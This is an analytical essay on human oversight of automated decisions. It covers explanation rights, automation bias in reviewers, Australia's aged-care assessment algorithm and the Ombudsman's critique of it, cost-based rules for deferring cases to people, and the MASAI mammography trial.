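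The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how far different data would have changed the result may be. The court accepted something close to a counterfactual explanation, despite what such explanations leave out. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether the explanations required by EU law had to be faithful to the model. The court's requirement that the company describe what it actually applied suggests that they do.

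A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A similar arrangement could work for fraud criteria. But the ruling concerns automated decisions, so a welfare department whose staff make the final decision may argue that the ruling does not apply.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation doesn't depend on who makes the final decision. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she bases the right on "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to pursue their interests within institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily leave. People need to know the rules beforehand to plan, and to know afterwards how the rules produced a decision to hold somebody to account for mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that they are also owed the reasons that are supposed to justify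 the rules. Telling a claimant that the decision would have been different if they had supplied a missing payslip would not meet that standard, because the claimant still couldn't judge whether the agency should have required the payslip.

Her argument works only if the burden of explanation is tolerable. It usually is for eligibility rules, since an agency has to write them down anyway and honest claimants benefit from knowing them. Fraud detection is harder because disclosing how a check works can make it ineffective. Even then, a department could tell people whether it chose them at random or because of a risk score, which would help a fraudster very little.

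## What a human reviewer adds, with the case of Australia's aged-care algorithm

A claimant who knows why software refused them still needs someone with the power to correct a mistake. Organisations usually give this job to a human reviewer. How much safety and fairness the reviewer adds depends on how many of the software's errors they fix and how many of its correct decisions they overturn. In experiments, people often miss the software's errors and overturn decisions it got right.

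### Accepting too much and overriding too much

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong output or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied the first of these errors. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made some suggestions wrong on purpose. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study had no unaided readings for comparison, so these gaps include the help that right suggestions gave as well as the harm that wrong ones did.

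Training in AI doesn't stop people from relying on its wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI. One randomly chosen group received correct advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%.

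The benefits agency could lose the value of its caseworkers if they defer to the software. On claims where the software is unsure, it gets 17% wrong, while caseworkers who decide for themselves get 10% wrong. If caseworkers instead adopt the software's answer on a share *d* of these claims, chosen more or less at random, their error rate becomes 10% + 7% × *d*. Once *d* passes about 43%, the errors they prevent are worth less, on average, than the $20 the agency pays for each review.

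Reviewers make the opposite mistake when they override software that was right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. When software is rarely wrong, as on the claims the agency's software rates as high-confidence, even a few such overrides can outweigh the errors reviewers correct.

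The same person can make both mistakes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, which did not uniformly improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated its prediction as separate evidence, although both opinions came largely from the same image. A radiologist who sees a shadow and learns that the AI flagged it too may become much more confident than two readings of the same image justify.

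### Human and AI combinations

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means the combination did better.

| What the combination was compared with | *g* |
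|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI advice made people better at these tasks, but when the AI was better than they were, letting them decide usually gave worse results than using the AI alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. In another, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence level or an explanation of its output made no reliable difference.

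In more than 95% of the systems behind these averages, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the averages are weak evidence about other ways of dividing the work. The experiments also appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, before the current generation of AI. As AI improves, it will probably outperform people on more tasks, and reviewers did the most damage on tasks where AI alone was better.

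*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined human review outside the laboratory, among bail judges in an American city who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the records of more lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

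90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. The weaker judges seemed to overreact to striking events, while the stronger ones made more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked.

A court could try to reserve overrides for the judges with the best records. It would need many cases for each judge, because some will look good by luck and do worse the following year. It would also need to separate overrides based on wrong predictions from those made for reasons of justice, which the algorithm did not consider.

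In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that seeing the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made them less accurate. The county's tool adds up points for a handful of facts, while the New York algorithm of Kleinberg and colleagues learned from a large set of past cases. This difference may explain why the county's tool did worse than judges and the New York algorithm did better. Neither finding will necessarily hold elsewhere, so an organisation has to measure its own software and reviewers.

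### Oversight rules and who takes the blame

Governments often require a reviewer without asking for such measurements. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. He argues that most people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can then justify using an algorithm it couldn't defend on its merits by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

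The Wisconsin Supreme Court followed this pattern in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing, partly because the scores would not be decisive and would come with written warnings about their limits. The warnings alone could not establish whether judges were able to correct for those limits.

Green's first claim is too strong if it covers every task, since people added a lot in the experiments where they were better than the AI. His second is hard to test, because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected without a reviewer to reassure them. But his remedy is sensible even if the claim is only sometimes true. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

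People become complacent when they supervise a system that is usually right. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) therefore argues that, apart from special cases, organisations should not use such systems for high-stakes decisions unless the systems are significantly better than people at the task. If a system is only about as good as its reviewers, they will relax and miss errors that they would have caught by working alone, but their complacency does little harm if the system is much better.

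By this standard, the benefits agency could use its software for the claims it handles with high confidence (2% wrong, against 7.5% for caseworkers) but not for the rest (17% against 10%). But the standard compares average accuracy, and a system with a better average can still make the same mistake in thousands of cases at once. An organisation would need a separate protection against that, such as an automatic limit on how many fraud findings it issues in a day.

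A reviewer who can't do the job may still take the blame for the result, a role Madeleine Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the woman behind the wheel, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been watching a television programme on her phone. But people are predictably bad at monotonous tasks like the one Uber had given her, watching a car that almost always drove itself.

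A reviewer needs time to read the evidence as well as the software's output. They also need information of their own, or at least a chance to form a view before seeing the software's decision, because a second opinion based on the first adds little. They need authority to change the result, and disagreeing must not be harder for them than agreeing. If a manager demands a written justification for every override but none for an acceptance, a busy reviewer will learn to accept the software's decisions.

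An agency can check whether these conditions are enough by slipping old claims with known answers into the reviewers' queue, some with a wrong software decision attached. It can then count how many wrong decisions the reviewers correct and how many right ones they overturn.

### How the Integrated Assessment Tool decides

Australia uses the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to determine whether an older person qualifies for government-funded help at home and how much they get. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the priority for Support at Home, the main programme, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors have not been able to change either result since a new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November 2025.

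Papers released under freedom of information law, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690* (2026), describe how the classification works:

1. The algorithm identifies what the person can do for themselves.
2. It assesses how far other help already meets their needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help.

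By law, an official called an assessment delegate makes the formal decision. But legal rules fix the criteria for each level of home support, and the department says the delegate can't approve a level other than the one the tool produces. A delegate's name on the decision therefore doesn't mean that anyone has judged whether the result is right. Assessors still help write the person's support plan, within the funding limits.

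The software still had a button for overriding the result. Just before the change, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessors to use it only for residential care and short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. The department also planned to monitor overrides and raise any misuse with the assessors' employers through contract management. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first, but an assessor could reasonably conclude that disagreeing was risky.

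Another Australian system had the reverse fault. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off job seekers' payments. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody updated the software, and it went on stopping payments incorrectly for more than two years. Officials can use discretion only if both the law and the software allow it.

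### The government's case and the complaints

The department argues that everyone with the same needs should get the same funding. Aged-care money is limited, so if a generous assessor could raise one person's level, someone with a stricter assessor might wait longer. An unrestricted override could also bring back the inconsistency that the algorithm was meant to remove, much as Kentucky judges in different counties treated people with the same risk score differently.

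Officials also cited the amount of data behind the tool. During a three-month trial in 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The actuarial firm Taylor Fry reviewed these data for the department, but mainly as a basis for a classification that would run alongside funding decisions made by people. The review's scope did not include whether the system was good enough to replace the human decision-maker. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding directly. It also found that assessors had used some tests, including those for depression and incontinence, in fewer than 3% of cases.

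Aged Care Guide reports that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. There had been 22,002 trial assessments, but both accounts could be true if the trial tested the questions and supplied data, and the final rules, which allowed no human override, came later.

Complaints soon reached the hundreds, according to *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) by MND Australia, a charity that represents people with motor neurone disease. The disease progressively takes away the ability to move, speak and breathe. An assessment records what somebody can do on one day, so a long wait is particularly dangerous for people whose condition worsens quickly. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes a family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

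Some experts criticised the IAT's design as well as individual results. According to an article in Aged Care Insite, the IAT combines 11 validated tests, but no study has checked how well the combined assessment predicts the services people need. The article also argues that each test has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tests are combined. This objection is less serious because, although errors can compound, combining tests can also reduce error when a mistake in one offsets a mistake in another.

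The main way to challenge a result is to ask the department within 28 days to reconsider it. In a February 2026 letter to the minister, *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms*, members of Parliament complained that these reviews could take up to three months while the person's condition got worse.

### Why the reviews don't give an error rate

By July 2026 the department had reported these outcomes, as Aged Care Guide lists them:

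| Outcome of review | Cases |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59%. This is not the algorithm's overall error rate, because people mostly ask for a review when a result looks too low, so reviewed decisions are likely to contain more errors than the rest. A reviewer may also change a result because an assessor entered something incorrectly or because the person's health has deteriorated. In those cases, the algorithm may have handled the original answers correctly.

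Dividing 132 by all assessments would instead understate how often results are wrong. Australia expects about half a million assessments this year, so the rate would be well below 0.1%, but many people with a wrong result never ask for a review because they are too ill or don't know that they can. Some of the 215 who withdrew may have given up, while others may have obtained what they wanted through a new assessment. The 92 affirmed decisions are not necessarily right clinically, since reviewers are presumably bound by the same criteria as the original delegates and could affirm a result that follows the rules but leaves a person without enough care.

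A random sample would give a much better answer. Experienced clinicians could assess people without seeing the tool's result and say what level of support each person needs. If they disagreed with the tool in 10% of 400 cases, the true rate of disagreement would probably lie between about 7% and 13%. The department would also need to have two clinicians assess some of the people, since clinicians disagree with each other too.

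### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had warned about this kind of problem in September 2025, shortly before the launch. His office's short report, *What if the computer is wrong?*, explains why agencies need to be willing to check automated decisions. In April 2026 he opened an investigation into complaints about the IAT. Critics objected that he was examining the complaints and not the algorithm, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026).

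The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his findings on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and launched it without a meaningful risk assessment. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he also found the department had failed to understand important parts of the legal framework it had set up, and might still not understand them. In his view, a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system is fair and consistent.

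Much of the report concerns the gap between what the department told the public and what it did. In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also found that the department had failed to follow two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. The commission had wanted people affected by automated decisions to get plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and access to the algorithms and the rules behind them, and it had wanted a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

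The human part of the system also had weaknesses. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report, says the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications or made sure that their employers met contractual quality controls.

The investigation did not measure the algorithm's clinical validity, as EconoTimes and SocialMag note, so it can't establish how often people received the wrong level of care. The findings support the conclusion that the department lacked adequate means of detecting and correcting errors, but not that its algorithm makes more errors than assessors did before.

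The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. According to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), the government has accepted six of the ten but declined to adopt a general override.

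### Escalation instead of override

The government has legislated for a narrower route, which it plans to introduce on 11 January 2027. An assessor will be able to advise that the tool can't properly assess somebody with a complex condition. If a delegate in the department agrees, the department will assess that person in another way. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, says this escalation is "importantly different" from an override.

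The difference between an override and an escalation route matters most for ordinary mistakes. Suppose a person has a common condition that the tool is designed to assess, but the assessor thinks the resulting level is plainly too low. With an override, the assessor or delegate could correct it. Escalation may not help, because the tool is suited to the person's condition. But sending difficult cases to one department could make exceptions more consistent than leaving them to assessors across the country. If the department studies the cases it receives, it would also create a record of what the tool misses.

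The opposition senator Anne Ruston has introduced a bill to restore assessors' discretion. According to HelloCare (2026), the bill would also require the department to explain in each notice how it used the tool, and let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment.

A Senate committee has since taken the same side in an interim report. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the algorithm, and found that flawed scoring was delaying care and pushing people into hospitals or residential homes too early. Yesil Science, a health-technology site, gives no figures for these harms. Without measuring the tool's accuracy, it is hard to separate harm caused by bad scores from harm caused by a shortage of care. The site also rightly points out that an override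 doesn't fix the rule that produced the wrong score. If assessors kept correcting the same mistake, the department would need to change the algorithm.

### What the four values gained and lost

The algorithm saves less labour than full automation would, because an assessor still has to interview every applicant. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* puts the assessment contracts at A$1.5bn over five years, or about A$300m a year. With half a million assessments a year, that comes to roughly A$600 each. The government already pays a qualified person to see the applicant, so having that person also check whether the result makes sense would add little to the cost. Letting assessors override the algorithm would cost money mainly by increasing the amount of care they award.

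Rae argues that the new system is faster, citing a median wait for an assessment of under a month, compared with up to ten months before. This compares a typical wait now with one of the longest waits then. The Audit Office puts the average wait at 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the change, excluding assessments in hospital. Waits may well have fallen since, but more assessors or shorter interviews could explain any improvement, because people mostly wait for an assessor and the algorithm runs after the interview. The Weekly SOURCE (2026) reported in March that some organisations were clearing their backlogs by conducting every assessment by phone or video, and that one assessor had asked an elderly couple to assess each other's needs.

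The overall effect on safety is unknown. Rae says the tool is more accurate than the old system, and critics say it underestimates people's needs, but neither side has the clinical comparison that would settle the matter. The government did, however, remove a chance to stop obvious errors before they took effect. Even when an assessor thinks the result is wrong, the person assessed now has to wait for a review, and may lose abilities during the wait that later help can't restore.

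On fairness, the tool gives the same result for the same recorded answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. A phone call may miss what a home visit would reveal, and assessors may be tempted to exaggerate a difficulty if that is the only way to reach the level they think is right. If assessors could openly override the tool and give a written reason, auditors could at least see where they disagree with it. Assessors are equally unable to override the tool for First Nations people, for whom the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing recommended including culturally appropriate tests in the tool. Those tests help only if the tool's other rules fit the answers they produce.

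Rae says there has "always been human oversight", because a person carries out each assessment. That person collects the evidence but can't answer for the result, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. Families are likely to direct their anger at the assessor who came to the house, even though the assessor may agree with them.

The tool could be much easier to explain than it has been. In October 2025 a department official wrote in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. A year later the Ombudsman said it was a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. Both descriptions are defensible. Specialists can follow the algorithm's rules and regression equations, but the official confirmed in the email that the legal rules did not include the equations for compounding factors. The department published information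 about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. An assessor who can reproduce a result could tell a family which answer kept their mother's funding low, and the family could check whether that answer was true.

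## Choosing case by case which decisions go to a person

Australia's aged-care tool fixes the level of support for everyone it assesses, however unusual their circumstances. An organisation can instead let software decide the cases it handles well and send the rest to people. This requires telling the two kinds of case apart before anyone knows the right answers.

### The deferral rule

Suppose that software would get a particular case wrong with probability pₛ, and a person would get it wrong with probability pₕ. If a review costs c and an error costs E, leaving the case to the software has an expected cost of pₛE, while sending it to a person costs c + pₕE. The review is worth paying for if

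pₛ − pₕ > c / E

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) traces this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a pattern-recognition system should withhold an answer. Chow assigned a fixed penalty to withholding and did not account for mistakes by whoever answered instead.

At the benefits agency, c / E is 20/500, so a review has to reduce the chance of error by more than 4 percentage points. On claims where the software is unsure, a caseworker reduces it by 7 points, from 17% to 10%. On the others, a caseworker would raise it by 5.5 points. The agency should therefore send people only the 20,000 unsure claims:

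| | Caseworkers decide all | Software decides all | Caseworkers decide unsure claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,600 |
| Labour | $2.0m | $0 | $0.4m |
| Cost of errors | $4.0m | $2.5m | $1.8m |
| **Total** | **$6.0m** | **$2.5m** | **$2.2m** |
| Error rate, group A | 7.9% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Error rate, group B | 9% | 11% | 6.8% |

The 7-point reduction in errors is an average, and the agency could do better by looking at the unsure claims more closely. Suppose the software gets 12% wrong on half of them and 22% on the other half, while caseworkers get 10% wrong on both. Having caseworkers review the first half reduces the error rate there by only 2 points, so the agency should automate those claims too. This would add 200 errors but lower the total cost to $2.1m.

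The rule also sets the two thresholds between which a person reviews a case. If the software gives a claim a calibrated probability p of being valid and picks the likelier answer, its chance of error is the smaller of p and 1 − p. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* points out that review by a perfect reviewer helps most when p is 0.5. If a caseworker is wrong 10% of the time, and a review must lower the chance of error by more than 4 percentage points to be worthwhile, the agency would review claims where the software's chance of error exceeds 14%. These are the claims with scores between 0.14 and 0.86. If the agency has too few caseworkers to review them all, it should start with the claims where it expects review to reduce error the most.

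Wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one rarely cost the same. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $900, a wrong payment costs $100 and a review costs $20. Even if the reviewer catches every error, a proposed payment is worth reviewing only when its chance of being wrong exceeds 20% (20/100). For a proposed refusal, the threshold is about 2% (20/900). Some laws go further and let software grant claims but not refuse them.

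### How accurate the reviewer has to be

An organisation that tests its software carefully may know much less about how often its reviewers are wrong. Yu and colleagues show why this matters with software that uses weather and river flow to judge whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. The software was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. The researchers' policy sent 44% of those days to a simulated reviewer. Overall accuracy fell to 91.3% when the reviewer was right 90% of the time, but rose to 93.6% when the reviewer was right 95% of the time.

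A reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered accuracy because the software was already right on about 93% of the days it sent for review. Those days were 44% of the total, so the 3-point drop lowered overall accuracy by about 1.3 points. The policy sent many days the software had probably judged correctly because the researchers had treated a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as having to do a review, and a false alarm as only 3 times as bad. With those weights, a 2% chance that a "safe" day is really warm justifies a check by a perfect reviewer.

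Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so it is a poor measure of a policy designed around unequal costs. But the costs don't clearly favour review either. With a perfect reviewer, the policy cost 0.567 a day, where 1 is the price of a review. Without any reviewer, software that raised the alarm more readily cost 0.596. Interpolating between the published results gives a cost of about 1.04 for the policy with a 90% accurate reviewer, if it made no allowance for the reviewer's mistakes. The reviewers were simulated and the prices were illustrative, but before paying for review, any organisation should check whether a different automatic threshold would achieve as much.

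The organisation also has to measure reviewers on the kinds of cases they will get. The benefits agency's caseworkers get 8% of all claims wrong but 10% of the uncertain ones, so the rule should use 10%.

Selective automation also costs more than full automation if reviewers defer to the software too often. If caseworkers adopt its answer on half of the uncertain claims, they get 13.5% of those claims wrong, and the agency's total cost rises to $2.55m, compared with $2.5m for full automation.

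### Whether reviewers should see the software's prediction

One way to prevent this is to hide the software's answer from the caseworker, but that also hides any useful information in it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how much that information helps. They recruited Americans online to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of a larger prize for accurate probability estimates. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers had calibrated its probabilities.

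In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability that the statement was true. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment added a good deal. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The researchers used these results to design policies for a second stage and listed them in a 2024 amendment to their pre-analysis plan. They then had 2,000 new participants judge eight statements under each policy.

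| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's prediction | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its prediction | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction | 74.9% |

Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). When people had to decide every case, seeing the predictions raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. This is because the AI's predictions are more informative when it is confident, although participants trusted their own judgement too much to benefit fully from them. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

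An organisation that automates its confident cases may therefore lose almost nothing by hiding the prediction from reviewers. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a similar conclusion from the earlier study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and others. Unless radiologists stop misjudging the AI's information, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help.

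The experiment did not account for the cost of people's time. The best policy sent roughly 45% of statements to people and was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, so 100 reviews prevented three or four errors. At the benefits agency's costs, 100 reviews would have to prevent more than four errors to be worth the money, so the policy would fall slightly short. Trained caseworkers with access to a claimant's records might do much better than the experiment's reviewers, who were members of the public and spent less than a minute on each statement.

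In an August 2026 update, the researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model that could search the web. Alone, it matched the database's answer on 86.4% of statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. Letting people decide everything with the model's help would reduce accuracy to 83.0%. The researchers didn't run a new experiment, and the estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. They also checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so the model was probably more accurate than its score.

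Their method assumes that a reviewer's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI reports. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, point out that this typically fails when the two rely on shared evidence, as in offices where people and software read the same file. Suppose fraud and honest error are equally likely until a document turns up that is three times as likely in a case of fraud as in one of honest error. The probability of fraud is then 75%. A caseworker who has read the document, and treats the software's warning about it as separate evidence, will triple the odds twice and arrive at 90%. In Amin and colleagues' model, people who double-count are never better off seeing the prediction when the overlap in evidence is large. The fact-checkers' judgements overlapped little with the AI's, so the case for hiding the prediction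 could be stronger in a benefits office.

### One reader or two in breast screening

The largest trial of case-by-case routing, Sweden's MASAI breast-screening trial, kept a person in every decision and varied how many radiologists read each mammogram. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to one in which an AI system first scored the images from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

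The routing accounts for the saving in labour. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That means about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The trial's own figure was 44%.

Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That alone doesn't show that screening improved, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore looked at interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Screening missed many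 of these cancers.

HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which is 12% fewer, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. The trial was designed to test whether the AI method was not worse by more than a set margin, and it showed this. The difference is too small to show that the method was better on this measure, despite headlines about a 12% cut.

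Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening, which raise the figure whether or not they would ever have caused harm. Most of these were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful. Longer follow-up would help show how many would have become dangerous.

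The trial also can't show that one radiologist working alone is as good as two. The software chose how many radiologists would read each scan and also highlighted suspicious areas for them, so the highlighting may have made up for the missing second reader. A hospital that let the software choose the number of readers but hid the highlighting, as the fact-checking results might suggest, would be using a method that MASAI did not test.

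### Learning to defer

MASAI's designers chose the routing rule by hand. Computer scientists have also trained software to choose for itself, a technique called learning to defer. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, describe a version by David Madras and colleagues, who in 2018 trained a predictor together with a selector. For each training case, the loss to be minimised is

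(1 − s) × (loss from the software's answer) + s × (loss from the person's answer)

where s is 1 if the selector sends the case to a person and 0 if it does not. The software then has no reason to improve on cases that people will decide, and can concentrate on the others. Adding up mistakes directly gives a formula that is hard to minimise, so researchers use smoother substitutes. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag derived a substitute that is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model it leads to the best possible rule.

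The method needs records of what people decided on the same cases, along with the right answers. The benefits agency would have to pay caseworkers to decide some claims that the software already handles well, and do this again as staff and rules change.

Even a perfect method of choosing who decides each case can be less accurate than combining what the person and the software know. In an example from Pugnana and colleagues, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is right. The software knows only the first fact and the expert only the second, so each is right half the time. Sending cases from one to the other can't raise accuracy above 50%, but telling the software the expert's fact raises it to 100%. The home-care assessor could likewise have reported the missing foot without taking over the decision. Combining knowledge helps less if neither side has much to add. When Agarwal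 and colleagues calculated the best way to combine participants' answers with the AI's probabilities, accuracy reached 75.3%, barely above the 74.9% from dividing up the cases.

A simpler approach is to leave the software as it is and apply Chow's rule to its confidence scores, but this works only if the scores are calibrated. Suppose the agency's software reports a 5% chance of error on 10,000 claims but actually gets 15% wrong. Caseworkers get 10% wrong, so the rule would leave the claims to the software. Sending them to caseworkers would prevent 500 errors, which would cost $250,000, for $200,000 in labour.

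In the river study, Yu and colleagues compared the plain confidence rule with a more elaborate model that estimated the risk of error from six kinds of signal. The elaborate model was slightly better at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be wrong, but it cost more (0.567 a day against 0.416) because it sent more days for review. When the researchers made the software overconfident, the plain rule's cost rose to 1.478, while the elaborate model's stayed at 0.566. Across twelve other prediction models, the elaborate version beat raw confidence scores on six, and so did a basic recalibration. An organisation should probably recalibrate its scores first and buy a more elaborate model only if that saves money in its own tests.

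### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

Calibration lasts only while new cases resemble the old ones. Yu and colleagues trained software on one stretch of the Columbia River and then applied it at ten other stations. It was much less reliable there, with errors on 34% to 83% of days, but the confidence rule sent only 8% to 36% of days for review.

The researchers also tried a check that measures how far each day's data lie from the training data and treats distant cases as very uncertain. It flagged every day at every new station, so a person had to review them all. With a perfect reviewer, this was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. This is a safe response to a new river, but the software does no useful work there until somebody recalibrates it.

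A check like this can miss cases where the right answer has changed but the data look the same. If parliament lowers the savings limit for a benefit, the next day's claims will resemble the previous day's, and software that still applies the old limit will decide some of them wrongly with high confidence.

Selective automation makes an software's confident mistakes hard to discover, because nobody reviews the cases where it is confident. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that software that happens to do well on its first few cases of some type may stop sending that type to experts, and so never receive the corrections that would reveal its real error rate. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence, so it keeps sending cases to experts until it has enough of their answers.

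The agency could also review a random sample of its automated decisions. Checking 1% of the high-confidence claims would cost only $16,000 a year at the usual price, but an ordinary review wouldn't reliably show which decisions were wrong, because caseworkers get 7.5% of these claims wrong and the software gets 2% wrong. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 9% of claims, and the caseworker will be wrong in four out of five of those disagreements. The agency would need two caseworkers to examine each sampled claim, or one with more time and better evidence.

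### When reviewers can't keep up

Each case sent to a person also delays the cases behind it. Saketos and colleagues add this delay to the deferral rule, so that software sends a case for review only if the expected loss from its error exceeds the cost of the review plus the loss from the extra waiting. The longer the queue, the lower the software's confidence must be to justify a review.

Waiting costs grow faster than the queue does. In one version of the model, experts finish at most one case in each period, with probability μ. If each waiting case costs w per period, clearing a queue of b cases costs

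w × b(b + 1) / 2μ

A queue of 10 costs 55w/μ to clear and a queue of 20 costs 210w/μ, almost four times as much.

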